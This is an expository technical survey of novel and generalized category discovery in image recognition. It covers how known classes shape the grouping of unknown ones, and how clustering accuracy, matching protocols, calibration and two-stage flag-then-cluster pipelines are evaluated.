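The theorem shows that good features exist but not that an algorithm will find them, because the sum $J$ contains $f^u$, the true classes of the unknown samples, which the learner does not have. Condition D also does not determine which grouping to use. A transformation that records shape, colour, texture and count would satisfy the condition for all four groupings of Clevr-4, and the learner would still have to choose one.

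### Samples as nodes of a graph

*When and How Does Known Class Help Discover Unknown Ones?* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2023) analyses how known classes influence the way unknown examples are grouped. In its opening example, a pool contains red mushrooms and umbrella-shaped mushrooms. The red mushrooms tend to form a group if strawberries are a known class, whereas grouping by shape is more likely if umbrellas are.

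They represent every possible image as a node in a graph. *Augmentation* means altering an image at random, for example by cropping or blurring it, and $\mathcal{T}(x \mid \bar x)$ is the probability that this turns image $\bar x$ into $x$. The strength of the link between two nodes is

$$w_{xx'} = \alpha \sum_{i} \mathbb{E}_{\bar x, \bar x' \sim \mathcal{P}_i}\, \mathcal{T}(x \mid \bar x)\,\mathcal{T}(x' \mid \bar x') + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\bar x \sim \mathcal{P}_u}\, \mathcal{T}(x \mid \bar x)\,\mathcal{T}(x' \mid \bar x)$$

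where $\mathcal{P}_i$ is the distribution of known class $i$, $\mathcal{P}_u$ is that of the pool, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The $\beta$ term links two images that could be alterations of the same unlabelled image. The $\alpha$ term is what labels add, and it links alterations of any two images in the same known class, however different they look.

Sun and colleagues then train a network to give linked images similar features and other images dissimilar ones. They prove that the features that minimise their training loss are, up to scaling, the $k$ strongest eigenvectors of the graph's normalised matrix of link strengths. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every node, and the strong eigenvectors give similar numbers to strongly linked nodes.

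A graph with five nodes shows the effect. The pool contains a red cube, a red sphere, a blue cube and a blue sphere, and the correct grouping is by colour. The fifth node is a labelled object. Suppose that objects of the same colour have a link of 0.20, objects of the same shape have a link of 0.25, and each object has a link of 1 to itself. If the labelled object is a red cylinder, the matrix, with the objects in the order red cylinder, red cube, red sphere, blue cube and blue sphere, is

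$$T = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.20 & 0.20 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.20 & 1 & 0.20 & 0.25 & 0 \\ 0.20 & 0.20 & 1 & 0 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0.25 & 0 & 1 & 0.20 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.25 & 0.20 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The network keeps two patterns. The stronger has the same sign on all four objects in the pool, so the other determines how the pool divides. The table gives the eigenvalues of the two candidates for this second pattern, a colour pattern (red against blue) and a shape pattern (cubes against spheres).

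| Labelled object | Links for same colour, same shape | Colour pattern | Shape pattern | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey cylinder | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.05 | By shape |
| Red cylinder | 0.20, 0.25 | 1.12 | 1.05 | By colour |
| Grey cylinder | 0.25, 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.95 | By colour |
| Grey cube | 0.25, 0.20 | 1.05 | 1.12 | By shape |

The grey cylinder shares no colour or shape with the pool, so it has no effect and the stronger kind of link determines the grouping. The red cylinder shifts the grouping to colour even though shape links are stronger. The grey cube does the reverse, replacing a correct grouping with a wrong one. Sun and colleagues calculate that, with the numbers in the first two rows, the labelled object needs a link of more than 0.08 to each red object to shift the grouping to colour.

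The example has only one labelled object, so the result would be the same if that red cylinder were unlabelled. Labels matter when a known class has several members. Putting a red cylinder and a red cone in one class links them directly and strengthens the colour pattern, while putting a red and a blue cylinder in one class would weaken it.

### The error bound and the condition for perfect separation

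For the general case, let $y$ be a vector with a 1 for every pool sample in a given unknown class and a 0 for the others. The features $U^*$ are good for this class if some linear combination of them comes close to $y$:

$$\mathcal{R}(U^*, y) = \min_\mu \lVert y - U^*\mu \rVert^2$$

In the five-node graph, this residual is 0 when the grouping is by colour and 1 when it is by shape. Let $U^\flat$ and $L^\flat$ contain the values of the discarded patterns on the pool and on the labelled samples. The residual then satisfies

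$$\mathcal{R}(U^*, y) \le \lVert (I - P_{L^\flat})\, U^{\flat\top} y \rVert^2.$$

The vector $U^{\flat\top} y$ is the class information missing from the kept patterns, which Sun and colleagues call the *ignorance space*. The matrix $P_{L^\flat}$ projects onto the directions that the labelled samples cover. Only the missing information outside those directions contributes to the bound.

Replacing the labelled samples with their average gives a bound on the number of pool samples that the best linear classifier gets wrong. It holds up to constant factors:

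$$\mathcal{E} \lesssim \frac{2N_u}{|\mathcal{Y}_u|}\left(\sum_{i} \mathfrak{T}(y_i)\,\bigl(1-\kappa(y_i)^2\bigr) + \frac{\lVert \dot A - \bar A\rVert}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}}\right)$$

Here $N_u$ is the number of pool samples and $|\mathcal{Y}_u|$ is the number of unknown classes. The *ignorance degree* $\mathfrak{T}$ is the length of the part of the class vector that the kept patterns miss, divided by the length of the whole vector. The *coverage* $\kappa$ is the cosine of the angle between the ignorance space and the knowledge from the known classes. The last term is the amount that averaging adds to the bound, and it grows when the kept eigenvalue $\sigma_k$ and the discarded eigenvalue $\sigma_{k+1}$ are close. Known classes thus lower the bound when the patterns kept from the pool alone miss part of the class vector and the known classes cover some of that part.

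Sun and colleagues also give a necessary and sufficient condition for a residual of exactly zero. There must be a vector $\omega$, with one entry per labelled sample, such that every discarded pattern $i$ satisfies

$$u_i^\top y = l_i^\top \omega,$$

where $u_i$ and $l_i$ are the pattern's values on the pool and on the labelled samples. An equivalent condition is that one can assign numbers to the labelled samples so that, together with $y$, they form a combination of the kept patterns. With the red cylinder this is possible: red objects get 1, blue objects get 0 and the cylinder gets 1.27. With the grey cylinder and stronger shape links, the discarded colour pattern adds up to 2 over the red objects and is 0 on the cylinder. No multiple of 0 equals 2, so the condition fails.

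This condition is for perfect separation, and known classes can help even when it does not hold. It depends on $y$, so nobody can check it before knowing the answer. The theory uses the error of the best linear classifier, which relies on the true classes, so it shows whether the features keep the unknown classes apart but not whether clustering will find them.

On CIFAR-100, with half of the 100 classes known, the method reached 51.8 per cent accuracy on the unknown classes when it learned from the pool alone. Adding the images of known classes without their labels raised accuracy to 53.3 per cent, and adding the labels raised it to 64.0 per cent, so most of the gain came from the labels.

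### Which known classes help

Labels helped less in other experiments. Li, Otholt and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Novel Class Discovery from the Labeled Set*, varied the similarity between known and unknown classes. They took 240 ImageNet classes in 30 broader categories, such as fruit and flowers, and split the categories into two halves. In each half, they assigned six classes per category to a known set of 90 classes and the other two to an unknown set of 30. Each unknown set thus had a similar known set from the same categories and a dissimilar one from the other half.

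The table shows accuracy on the unknown classes for UNO, the strongest of five methods in the study. UNO trains one classifier on both true labels and *pseudo-labels*, which the model itself assigns to unlabelled samples.

| UNO learns from | First unknown set, similar known classes | First unknown set, dissimilar | Second unknown set, similar | Second unknown set, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
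| Pool only | 70.5 | 70.5 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| Pool and known images without labels | 79.6 | 80.3 | 89.2 | 85.3 |
| Pool and known images with labels | 83.9 | 77.2 | 88.3 | 77.5 |

The extra images raised accuracy by 9 to 17 points in every case. Labels of similar classes added about four points for one unknown set and made no clear difference for the other. Labels of dissimilar classes lowered accuracy by three and eight points, similar to the grey cube's effect in the graph.

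The effect of labels also depends on the method. In a fuller version of the study, *Supervised Knowledge May Hurt Novel Class Discovery Performance* (2023), two older methods did worse with labels on this benchmark even when the known classes were similar, with one falling from 64.9 to 55.3 per cent. On CIFAR-100 with half the classes known, labels lowered UNO's accuracy from 64.1 to 62.2, whereas Sun and colleagues measured a gain of almost eleven points for their own method. The two groups report different accuracies for UNO with labels on this split (62.2 and 52.9), so their training set-ups evidently differ.

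To measure similarity without relying on a hierarchy of categories, Li, Otholt and colleagues defined *transfer flow*, called *transfer leakage* in the earlier version:

$$\text{T-Flow} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{MMD}^2\bigl(p(X) \mid Y,\; p(X') \mid Y'\bigr)\right]$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent pool samples from the unknown classes $Y$ and $Y'$, and $p(X)$ is the vector of probabilities that a classifier trained on the known classes gives to $X$. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures how much two distributions differ. Transfer flow is zero exactly when the probabilities for the known classes contain no information about the unknown class. Transfer flow was 0.71 and 0.72 for the similar known sets and 0.36 and 0.33 for the dissimilar ones.

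Transfer flow can miss a failure on one pair of classes because it averages over pairs. In the running example, U1 and U2 have the same distribution of probabilities and contribute nothing, but U3 differs from both and makes the average positive. Transfer flow also requires the true unknown classes, so the researchers propose a version that uses clusters instead. They computed this version on features trained with labels and on features trained without them. In all four ImageNet comparisons where one kind of training was clearly more accurate, the cluster version was higher for that kind.

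Similar known classes can also lower accuracy when the pool mixes known and unknown classes. In *Labeled Data Selection for Category Discovery*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2024) trained SimGCD on DINOv2 features and used the datasets' own hierarchies to choose known classes that were similar, moderately similar or dissimilar to the unknown ones. They also tried insects as the labelled classes. The table gives accuracy on the unknown classes.

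| Known classes | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (k-means on DINOv2 features) | 32.1 | 13.8 | 16.8 |
| Similar | 47.6 | 43.4 | 40.0 |
| Moderately similar | 79.7 | 43.2 | 56.6 |
| Dissimilar | 61.4 | 38.4 | 47.6 |
| All three groups | 57.7 | 45.0 | 51.8 |
| Insects | 3.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 |

With similar known classes, most errors were failures of flagging, in which the method assigned unknown samples to a known class. With dissimilar classes or insects, the method usually recognised the samples as new but put them in the wrong new group. Known classes of intermediate similarity worked best on birds and aircraft. In the ImageNet study, the most similar classes usually did best, possibly because the pool contained no known classes and so flagging errors could not occur. The "dissimilar" birds are also probably closer to the unknown classes than flowers are to fruit, since they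 are still birds.

### How many known classes are enough

Sarkar, Kim and Sun (2025), in *How many classes do we need to see for novel class discovery?*, varied the number of known classes. Most of their experiments used dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes that vary in position, orientation and size. In each of twelve experiments, one property defined the classes, and the other properties were either fixed or free to vary. For example, each horizontal position could be a separate class. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on the known classes and ran k-means on its activations, giving it the correct number of unknown classes.

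When position or orientation defined the classes, accuracy rose quickly with the first few known classes and then levelled off. It was still rising at the largest number of known classes tested when the classes were shapes between a square and a circle. Unknown classes that lay between known ones, such as intermediate positions, were easier to discover than those outside the known range, but accuracy levelled off in both cases. A deeper network, ResNet-50, did not consistently improve results.

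The running example suggests one reason for the plateau. A classifier trained on K1 and K2 can ignore height, but a third known class at (0, 12) would make height useful for telling the classes apart. A fourth class would add no new direction, because the plane has only two.

On the bird photographs of CUB, accuracy was again generally higher with more known classes and fewer unknown ones. But unknown species from the same families as the known species were not consistently easier to tell apart than species from other families. Because every known class had the same number of images, adding known classes also added labelled data, and the experiments cannot separate the two effects. Sarkar and colleagues named each cluster after its most common class, which is more lenient than one-to-one matching because two clusters can share a name.

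### Whether pretrained features remove the assumption

A network pretrained on millions of images already represents many differences between objects, so it may no longer need to learn its features from the known classes. Results on Clevr-4 partly support this. Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman trained SimGCD from different networks on each of the dataset's four groupings, with half of the classes known. With DINOv2, accuracy on colour was 87.4 per cent, compared with 11.6 per cent for k-means, so the labels redirected a network that strongly favoured shape. *GET* (2024) reports that CLIP reaches nearly 99 per cent on shape, colour and count.

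The original preference partly remained, however. A small ResNet-18 without any pretraining reached 96.7 per cent on colour and 67.6 on count, compared with 87.4 and 51.3 for DINOv2. DINOv2 did better on texture, 76.5 to 58.1, but the small network had a slightly higher average over all four groupings. In *GET*, texture was also the hard case for CLIP. SimGCD reached 75.1 per cent on unknown textures, and its results varied widely between runs.

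This tendency is hard to notice on ordinary benchmarks, because the correct grouping is by type of object, which is also how most pretrained networks tend to group images. Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman report that k-means on DINOv2 features, without labels, groups 68 per cent of the bird photographs in CUB correctly. Zhao, Lang and colleagues report only 34 per cent for a similar test, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A high score on such a benchmark may therefore come from the pretrained network and not from the known classes. The choice of known classes still matters with strong features, since labels of the wrong kind in the insect experiment reduced accuracy on unknown birds from 32.1 to 3.4 per cent.

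Some newer methods replace the labelled examples with a word. *Interpretable Text-Guided Image Clustering via Iterative Search* (2025) assumes the user has no labelled classes and knows only the name of the grouping criterion, such as "colour". *Semantic Purification for Conditional Representation Learning* (2026) also produces features for a named criterion and tests them on all four groupings of Clevr-4. These methods don't need known classes that resemble the unknown ones, but someone must still specify the grouping, and the pretrained model must associate the word with the right image features.

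Pretraining also makes it less clear which classes are unknown. Sarkar and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird, and tested it on "unknown" bird species. The classifier had no labels for those species, but the network had already learned features that distinguish birds. Such results may not carry over to classes unlike anything in the pretraining data.

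## How flagging and grouping are measured

The accuracies on unknown classes in the previous section depend on how an evaluator scores arbitrarily numbered groups. They also measure only one of three aspects of performance that a test can measure, and a method may do well on one and badly on another.

| Question | Usual measure | Samples it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Did the method flag the sample? | AUROC of the flag score | Known and unknown |
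| Did it put the sample with others of its class? | Clustering accuracy, normalised mutual information | Unknown |
| Did it recognise the known class? | Accuracy | Known |

### Measures of flagging

AUROC compares unknown samples with known ones without using a threshold, but a working system has to choose a threshold. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) therefore reports two measures for classifiers of tabular data. It withholds one class at a time from training, mixes that class's samples with an equal number of known ones, and computes the AUROC. It also counts the withheld samples whose highest predicted probability falls in a low-confidence band, such as 0.4 to 0.6.

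The two measures can give very different results. In the running example, the highest softmax probability has an AUROC of 0.97 for U1, but only about 5 per cent of U1's samples have a highest probability below 0.6, because softmax changes so sharply there. Withholding one class at a time also leaves nothing to group, because all the unknown samples belong to the same class.

Category-discovery methods often have no flag score. They flag a sample by placing it in a new group, so the natural measure is the share of unknown samples they place in new groups. Tests of object detectors similarly measure the share of unknown objects found.

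None of these measures reflects whether an unknown class is worth learning. Alfarisy, Ong and Malik (2023), in *Model Evaluation for Domain Identification of Unknown Classes in Open-World Recognition*, give the example of a waste-collecting robot, which should learn new kinds of waste but not every other object it encounters. They train a classifier to separate relevant from irrelevant classes and test it on classes of both kinds that were not used in training. Their score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on relevant and irrelevant samples, so the far more numerous irrelevant objects do not dominate it.

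### Matching groups to classes

Accuracy on known classes can be counted directly because the labelled examples tie each known output to one class. If a sample of K2 is assigned to the output for K1, it counts as an error. New groups aren't tied to classes in advance, so an evaluator must decide which unknown class each group represents before measuring accuracy.

Suppose that a method sorts 100 samples from each unknown class of the running example into groups A, B and C:

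| Group | U1 | U2 | U3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 50 | 100 |

Taking the largest counts first pairs C with U3 and A with U1, which leaves B with U2 and gives 100 + 55 + 5 = 160 correct samples. Keeping C with U3 but pairing A with U2 and B with U1 gives 45 + 40 + 100 = 185, the highest total of the six possible pairings. *Hungarian matching* finds the best one-to-one pairing without trying every one, which would be impossible for the 100 unknown bird species in the usual split of CUB.

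*Clustering accuracy* is the share of correct samples under the best pairing, here 185 of 300, or 62 per cent. *ProtoGCD* (2025) gives the standard formula for $M$ samples with true classes $y_i$ and predicted groups $\hat y_i$:

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \max_{p}\, \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{y_i = p(\hat y_i)\}$$

Here $p$ ranges over the one-to-one pairings of groups with classes. If there are more groups than classes, the samples in the extra groups count as errors. Naming each group after its most common class, as Sarkar and colleagues did, would give 195 correct samples.

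*Normalised mutual information* (NMI) needs no pairing. It measures how much the group $G$ reveals about the class $Y$, relative to the entropies of both. A common version is

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{2\, I(Y;G)}{H(Y)+H(G)}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect grouping and 0 if the groups contain no information about the classes. The *adjusted Rand index* instead counts the pairs of samples that share both a class and a group, and corrects for the number expected by chance. It is closest to the definition of grouping in the first section, which concerns pairs. The measures treat errors differently:

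| Grouping of the 300 samples | Clustering accuracy | NMI | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups A, B and C above | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Perfect, except that U1 is in two halves | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Perfect, except that U1 and U2 are merged | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Every sample in its own group | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

NMI penalises splitting only lightly, and even a method that groups nothing scores 0.32. NMI and accuracy also differ in real results. *Towards Calibrated Deep Clustering Network* (Jia, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compares variants of a clustering model on CIFAR-20, which sorts the CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 broader categories. Two variants had nearly the same accuracy, 44.4 and 43.3 per cent, but their NMI was 52.3 and 43.2 per cent.

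### One matching or two

When a pool mixes known and unknown samples, outputs can be matched to classes over all samples together or separately for the known and unknown ones. Early work on novel class discovery matched them separately, which lets one output count as correct for two classes. Suppose a method puts all of K2 and U3 into the output for K2. Separate matchings pair that output with K2 for the known samples and with U3 for the unknown ones, so both classes score 100 per cent even though the method flagged none of U3 as unknown.

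Vaze and colleagues replaced this with a single matching over the whole pool, which assigns each output to only one class. The evaluator then uses that matching to report accuracy for all samples, for known classes and for unknown classes. Tang and colleagues report both versions for on-the-fly category discovery but use the single matching as their main measure, because it penalises splitting known classes into fragments and mixing known and unknown samples in one group.

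Most tests score a method on the same unlabelled samples it trained on, but *PromptCAL* (2022) also tests on unseen data to check whether the model learned a rule that applies to later samples.

### How global matching hides errors

A single matching of outputs to classes is fair when every output is a cluster with no class assigned in advance. Many newer methods, such as SimGCD, instead train a classifier with one output for each known class and one for each expected unknown class. The labelled examples tie each known output to a specific class, but the usual evaluation still lets the matching assign it to a different one.

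Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery*, call such a reassignment *semantic mismapping*. They illustrate it with part of a confusion table for one known and one unknown class:

| Output | Samples of the known class | Samples of the unknown class |
|---|---|---|
| Known class | 7 | 46 |
| New group | 44 | 5 |

If the known output keeps its meaning, the classifier gets 7 + 5 = 12 of 102 predictions right. Swapping the meanings of the two outputs raises this to 46 + 44 = 90, so global matching swaps them. The 46 unknown samples that the classifier failed to flag then count as successful discoveries.

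Longer exchanges are possible too. Output 1 may take the class of output 2, output 2 that of output 3, and output 3 that of output 1. Any reassignment breaks down into such cycles, which leads to an exact condition. Let $n(y, o)$ be the number of samples of class $y$ that went to output $o$. Start from the best pairing that leaves the known outputs alone, and let $o_i$ be the output paired with class $y_i$. For a cycle through the classes $y_1, \dots, y_k$, with $y_{k+1} = y_1$, the margin is

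$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{k} n(y_i, o_i) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} n(y_{i+1}, o_i).$$

A cycle's margin is the number of correct predictions it loses minus the number it gains. In the example, the margin is (7 − 46) + (5 − 44) = 12 − 90 = −78. Global matching inflates the overall score if and only if some cycle that includes a known class has a negative margin. Cycles among unknown classes alone cannot raise the score, because the starting pairing is already the best one for them.

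In the running example, suppose the pool contains 100 samples of K2 and 120 of U3, and the classifier puts them all in the K2 output, leaving one new group empty. The margin for swapping these two outputs is (100 − 120) + (0 − 0) = −20, so global matching would assign the K2 output to U3. Accuracy would then be 100 per cent on U3, which the classifier never flagged, and zero on K2, which it recognised perfectly.

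According to Wang and colleagues, Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman had already noticed that global matching can give a method some accuracy on unknown classes even when it puts no sample in a new group, but kept the protocol. The evaluation of FRoST, an earlier method, preserved the meaning of known outputs, but only for novel class discovery.

### The corrected protocol

Wang and colleagues propose *semantics-preserving evaluation*, which has three rules:

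- A known output keeps its class, and the evaluator checks it directly against the true labels.
- Hungarian matching pairs only the new groups with the unknown classes.
- A known sample in a new group, or an unknown sample in a known output, is always an error.

They scored the same predictions under both protocols for seven combinations of method and pretrained network. The table shows by how many percentage points global matching overestimated accuracy on the unknown classes.

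| Dataset | Classes in total | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0 |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0 to 2.07 |
| CUB (birds) | 200 | −0.30 to 1.97 |
| Aircraft | 100 | 0.18 to 2.99 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 1.62 to 12.29 |
| ImageNet-1K (three combinations) | 1,000 | 5.19 to 7.36 |
| Herbarium 19 (plants) | 683 | 17.40 to 25.63 |

Global matching does not overestimate accuracy when classes are few and easy to tell apart, because correct predictions then outnumber the errors that a swap would count as correct. The overestimate also appears on ImageNet-1K, so it is not confined to datasets of closely related species or models. For unknown classes alone, global matching can slightly underestimate accuracy, because it maximises accuracy over the whole pool and sometimes matches fewer unknown samples correctly to gain known ones. It never lowers overall accuracy.

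The largest overestimate came from SimGCD with a CLIP network on Herbarium 19. Global matching reassigned 123 of the 341 known outputs, 119 of them to unknown species. As a result, 3,076 more of the 25,356 images counted as correct, which raised overall accuracy by 12.13 points. This increase equals the total of the cycle margins. The table gives all seven results on this dataset, with ranks for the unknown species in brackets. DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2, is a network trained on unlabelled images.

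| Method and network | Unknown, global | Unknown, corrected | Known, global | Known, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GET, CLIP | 41.11 (1) | 17.10 (4) | 63.75 | 78.52 |
| SimGCD, CLIP | 38.26 (2) | 12.63 (7) | 64.39 | 77.34 |
| GET-TAR, CLIP | 37.77 (3) | 16.46 (5) | 65.08 | 78.59 |
| LegoGCD, DINO | 37.48 (4) | 17.98 (2) | 58.47 | 69.02 |
| SimGCD, DINO | 36.72 (5) | 17.66 (3) | 57.47 | 67.09 |
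| ProtoGCD, DINO | 35.92 (6) | 18.52 (1) | 58.28 | 68.04 |
| SimGCD-BIA, DINO | 35.65 (7) | 16.34 (6) | 55.30 | 65.47 |

Under the corrected scores, the method ranked first by global matching drops to fourth, the second drops to last, and ProtoGCD rises from sixth to first. This order matters less than the fall in scores from nearly 40 per cent to below 20, because six of the seven corrected scores lie within 2.2 points of one another. Global matching also understated every method's accuracy on known species by 10 to 15 points. Wang and colleagues propose two training losses to reduce the underlying errors, which raised the corrected accuracy of SimGCD with CLIP on unknown species from 12.63 to 43.56 per cent.

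The protocol also works for methods that cluster the whole pool and have no fixed outputs, with the labelled samples determining which cluster stands for each known class. One such method, SelEx, had overestimates of only 0.30 to 2.75 points on five datasets. On Herbarium 19, only 83 per cent of the labelled samples were in the cluster chosen for their class, so the known clusters are less certain there.

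The corrected accuracy still mixes flagging with grouping, because it equals the share of unknown samples assigned to a new group multiplied by the accuracy among those samples. In the small confusion table, only 5 of 51 unknown samples were assigned to the new group, all correctly, so the 10 per cent accuracy is due to poor flagging alone. Some of the low scores on Herbarium 19 may have a similar cause. Wang and colleagues plotted the features of ten unknown species for GET and GET-TAR and found that several already formed distinct clusters, although accuracy was about 17 per cent. Reporting the two factors separately would show which task failed.

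### Is confidence in a grouping calibrated?

All the measures so far score decisions or rankings. They do not test whether a stated probability is correct. A model is *calibrated* if its predictions are right as often as its confidence implies. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of ten predictions with a confidence of 0.7, of which seven should be correct. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which sorts the $N$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

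$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\, \bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$.

There seem to be no tests of this kind for category discovery. The closest is a study by Jia and colleagues of deep clustering without any known classes. The table gives accuracy after Hungarian matching, then calibration error, both in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 | Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) |
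|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE-2 | 84.4, 15.4 | 47.6, 52.3 | 30.5, 48.5 |
| SCAN-3 | 90.3, 6.7 | 51.2, 39.0 | 25.8, 48.8 |
| Jia and colleagues' method | 94.9, 1.1 | 61.7, 4.9 | 33.9, 11.0 |
| Ordinary classifier with labels | 89.7, 4.0 | 71.7, 11.0 | 47.7, 5.1 |

On CIFAR-20, the accuracy and calibration error of SPICE-2 add up to 99.9%, so its confidence was probably close to 100% for every assignment, though fewer than half were correct. Jia and colleagues attribute this overconfidence mainly to training on the model's own labels. To reduce it without using true labels, they train a second output layer to reproduce the average prediction among samples with similar features, which lowers confidence where those samples' predictions differ.

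A low calibration error alone does not show that a grouping is good. On CIFAR-20, the randomly initialised model had an accuracy of only 10.4 per cent, but its calibration error was 4.9, the same as after training. The study also gives every method the correct number of clusters.

Applying the same test to category discovery would require care with the matching. If all 102 predictions in Wang and colleagues' small table had a confidence of 0.9, global matching would give an accuracy of 88 per cent and make the classifier look well calibrated, but the corrected protocol would give an accuracy of 12 per cent.

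The probability that two samples share a class can be evaluated without matching, because it does not depend on how the groups are numbered. *A Generalized Bayesian Approach to Clustering with Dimension Reduction* (2026) estimates this probability by drawing many plausible groupings and counting how often each pair ends up together. One pair of handwritten digits had a probability of 0.51 and another 1.00, and on two other datasets nearly all pairs were close to 0 or 1. These estimates assume that the fitted features and the chosen number of clusters are right. If they are calibrated, about half of all pairs near 0.5 share a class, which an evaluator could check with labelled data.

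The idea extends to whole groups. *Uncertainty Quantification in Bayesian Clustering* (2025) computes the probability that all members of a group belong together. In one example with four groups, this probability ranged from 0.79 to 0.92. It would help a biologist decide whether a cluster of unassigned cells is one new type, but it depends on the model in the same way.

Hur, Nath and Allen (2026), in *Inference for Clustering*, aim for a guarantee that relies less on the model. For each sample they produce a set of possible cluster labels that should include the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. Adding up a clustering model's own probabilities until they reach 0.9 does not guarantee this, because those probabilities may be wrong. The resulting sets can also be too large. If the right label has probability 0.8 and four others have 0.025 each, the set must include all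 five to reach 0.9.

The method splits the data in two and clusters each half. It draws each sample's label at random from its cluster probabilities, so the labels reflect uncertainty about which cluster the sample belongs to. A matching step aligns the cluster numbers between the halves, and a classifier trained on one half then predicts the labels of the other. The size of its errors determines how large the prediction sets must be.

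The guarantee weakens if the estimated probabilities are far from the true ones or if replacing one sample changes the clustering a lot. In simulations with mixture models, the sets included the true label as often as intended. *Weighted Conformal Clustering* (2026) extends the approach to data with many features and to clusters of irregular shape.

The coverage is averaged over all samples, so sets that always include the right label for common known classes could reach 90 per cent coverage while missing a rare unknown class every time. Hur and colleagues also assume that the number of clusters is known, but for unknown classes it seldom is.

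## Flagging first and grouping later, or learning both together

A system can flag unknown samples with an uncertainty threshold and then cluster them into classes, or it can train one network to do both together. The two-stage design is simpler, but the threshold's errors carry over into the clustering. Joint training needs no threshold, but the network learns the labelled classes faster than the unknown ones and tends to assign unknown samples to the labelled classes.

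### A threshold followed by clustering

Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *OpenGCD*, applied the two-stage design to open-world recognition, where people would otherwise sort the flagged samples one at a time. Their system works in rounds:

1. A vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet photographs without their labels, turns each image into features. Its weights never change.
2. A classifier fitted to the labelled features gives each new image a probability $p_c$ for every known class.
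3. The system computes the uncertainty $u = 1 - \max_c p_c$ and flags the image if $\alpha u$ exceeds every $p_c$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant.
4. A semi-supervised form of k-means divides the flagged images. One centre starts at each known class, and the others tend to start far from existing centres. Stored labelled examples keep their true classes throughout.
5. A person removes misplaced images from each new group and names it, and the classifier then learns the new classes.

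If the fourth step assigns a flagged image to the centre of a known class, the image returns to that class, so the second stage can correct some false flags.

The third step flags an image exactly when its highest probability is below $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, because that is when $\alpha u$ exceeds every $p_c$. When $\alpha$ is 1, this threshold is one half. With boosted decision trees as the classifier, a search over values of $\alpha$ selected 1 for the bird photographs of CUB and much larger values for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the threshold was above 0.99.

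Gao and colleagues also pass $\alpha u$ and the class probabilities through a second softmax, which gives "unknown" its own probability. This does not change which images the system flags, and the results are hard to interpret as probabilities. With 80 known species and $\alpha = 1$, a species receives only 0.03 even when the classifier is completely certain of it.

The flagging score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on known samples and accuracy on unknown samples, which all share the single label "unknown". The grouping score replaces the accuracy on unknown samples with clustering accuracy on the unknown classes. It compares predictions for known classes directly with their labels, as the corrected protocol of 2026 does. The table gives first-round results with boosted trees, in per cent.

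| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown classes | 4 and 2 | 40 and 20 | 80 and 40 |
| Flagging | 83.0 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| Grouping, all flagged images in one group | 49.5 | 8.5 | 4.7 |
| Grouping, semi-supervised k-means | 85.1 | 54.2 | 23.8 |

Most of the grouping score comes from the clustering step, but on CUB it still leaves the human labeller much to correct. Good flagging also did not guarantee good grouping. When Gao and colleagues attached their clustering step to an older recognition method, B-DOC, it flagged CIFAR-10 images slightly better than their own system (85.7) but scored only 40.4 for grouping. They attribute this to B-DOC storing typical members of each known class, whereas OpenGCD stores varied ones, which cover more of the space the class occupies.

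### How flagging errors reach the groups

Suppose the pool in the running example contains 100 samples of each class. A system flags samples whose highest softmax probability is below a threshold, set so that it wrongly flags 5 per cent of known samples. It flags 82 samples of U1, 82 of U2, none of U3 and ten known samples, which lie near (0, 0), between K1 and K2, where the classifier is unsure.

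Ordinary k-means with three groups then puts U1, U2 and the ten known samples in separate groups. U3 has no group because all 100 of its samples were already labelled K2. Accuracy on the unknown classes is 164 out of 300, or 55 per cent, even though k-means separated U1 from U2 perfectly.

OpenGCD's version of k-means would return the ten stray samples to the known classes, since they are about 2 units from a known centre and 6 from U1 and U2. It could not recover U3, because U3 never reaches the second stage. If it still looked for three new groups, it would probably split U1 or U2 in two, and accuracy would fall to 41 per cent (123 of 300). If the flag score were the distance to the nearest known centre, ordinary k-means would group almost all 300 samples correctly.

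A later step can return a known sample flagged by mistake to the known classes, but it cannot recover an unknown sample that passed as known. This is a reason to set a low threshold, which flags more samples. If the threshold is so low that the system flags everything, the second stage becomes generalized category discovery on the whole pool.

When unknown samples are rare, known samples can make up much of what generous flagging passes to the grouping stage. Suppose a pool has 9,000 known samples and ten unknown classes of 100 samples each, and the threshold flags 80 per cent of the unknown samples and 5 per cent of the known ones. The grouping stage then receives 800 unknown and 450 known samples, so 36 per cent of its input is known. If those 450 come mainly from three known classes that the classifier confuses, they can form groups of about 150, larger than any real new class.

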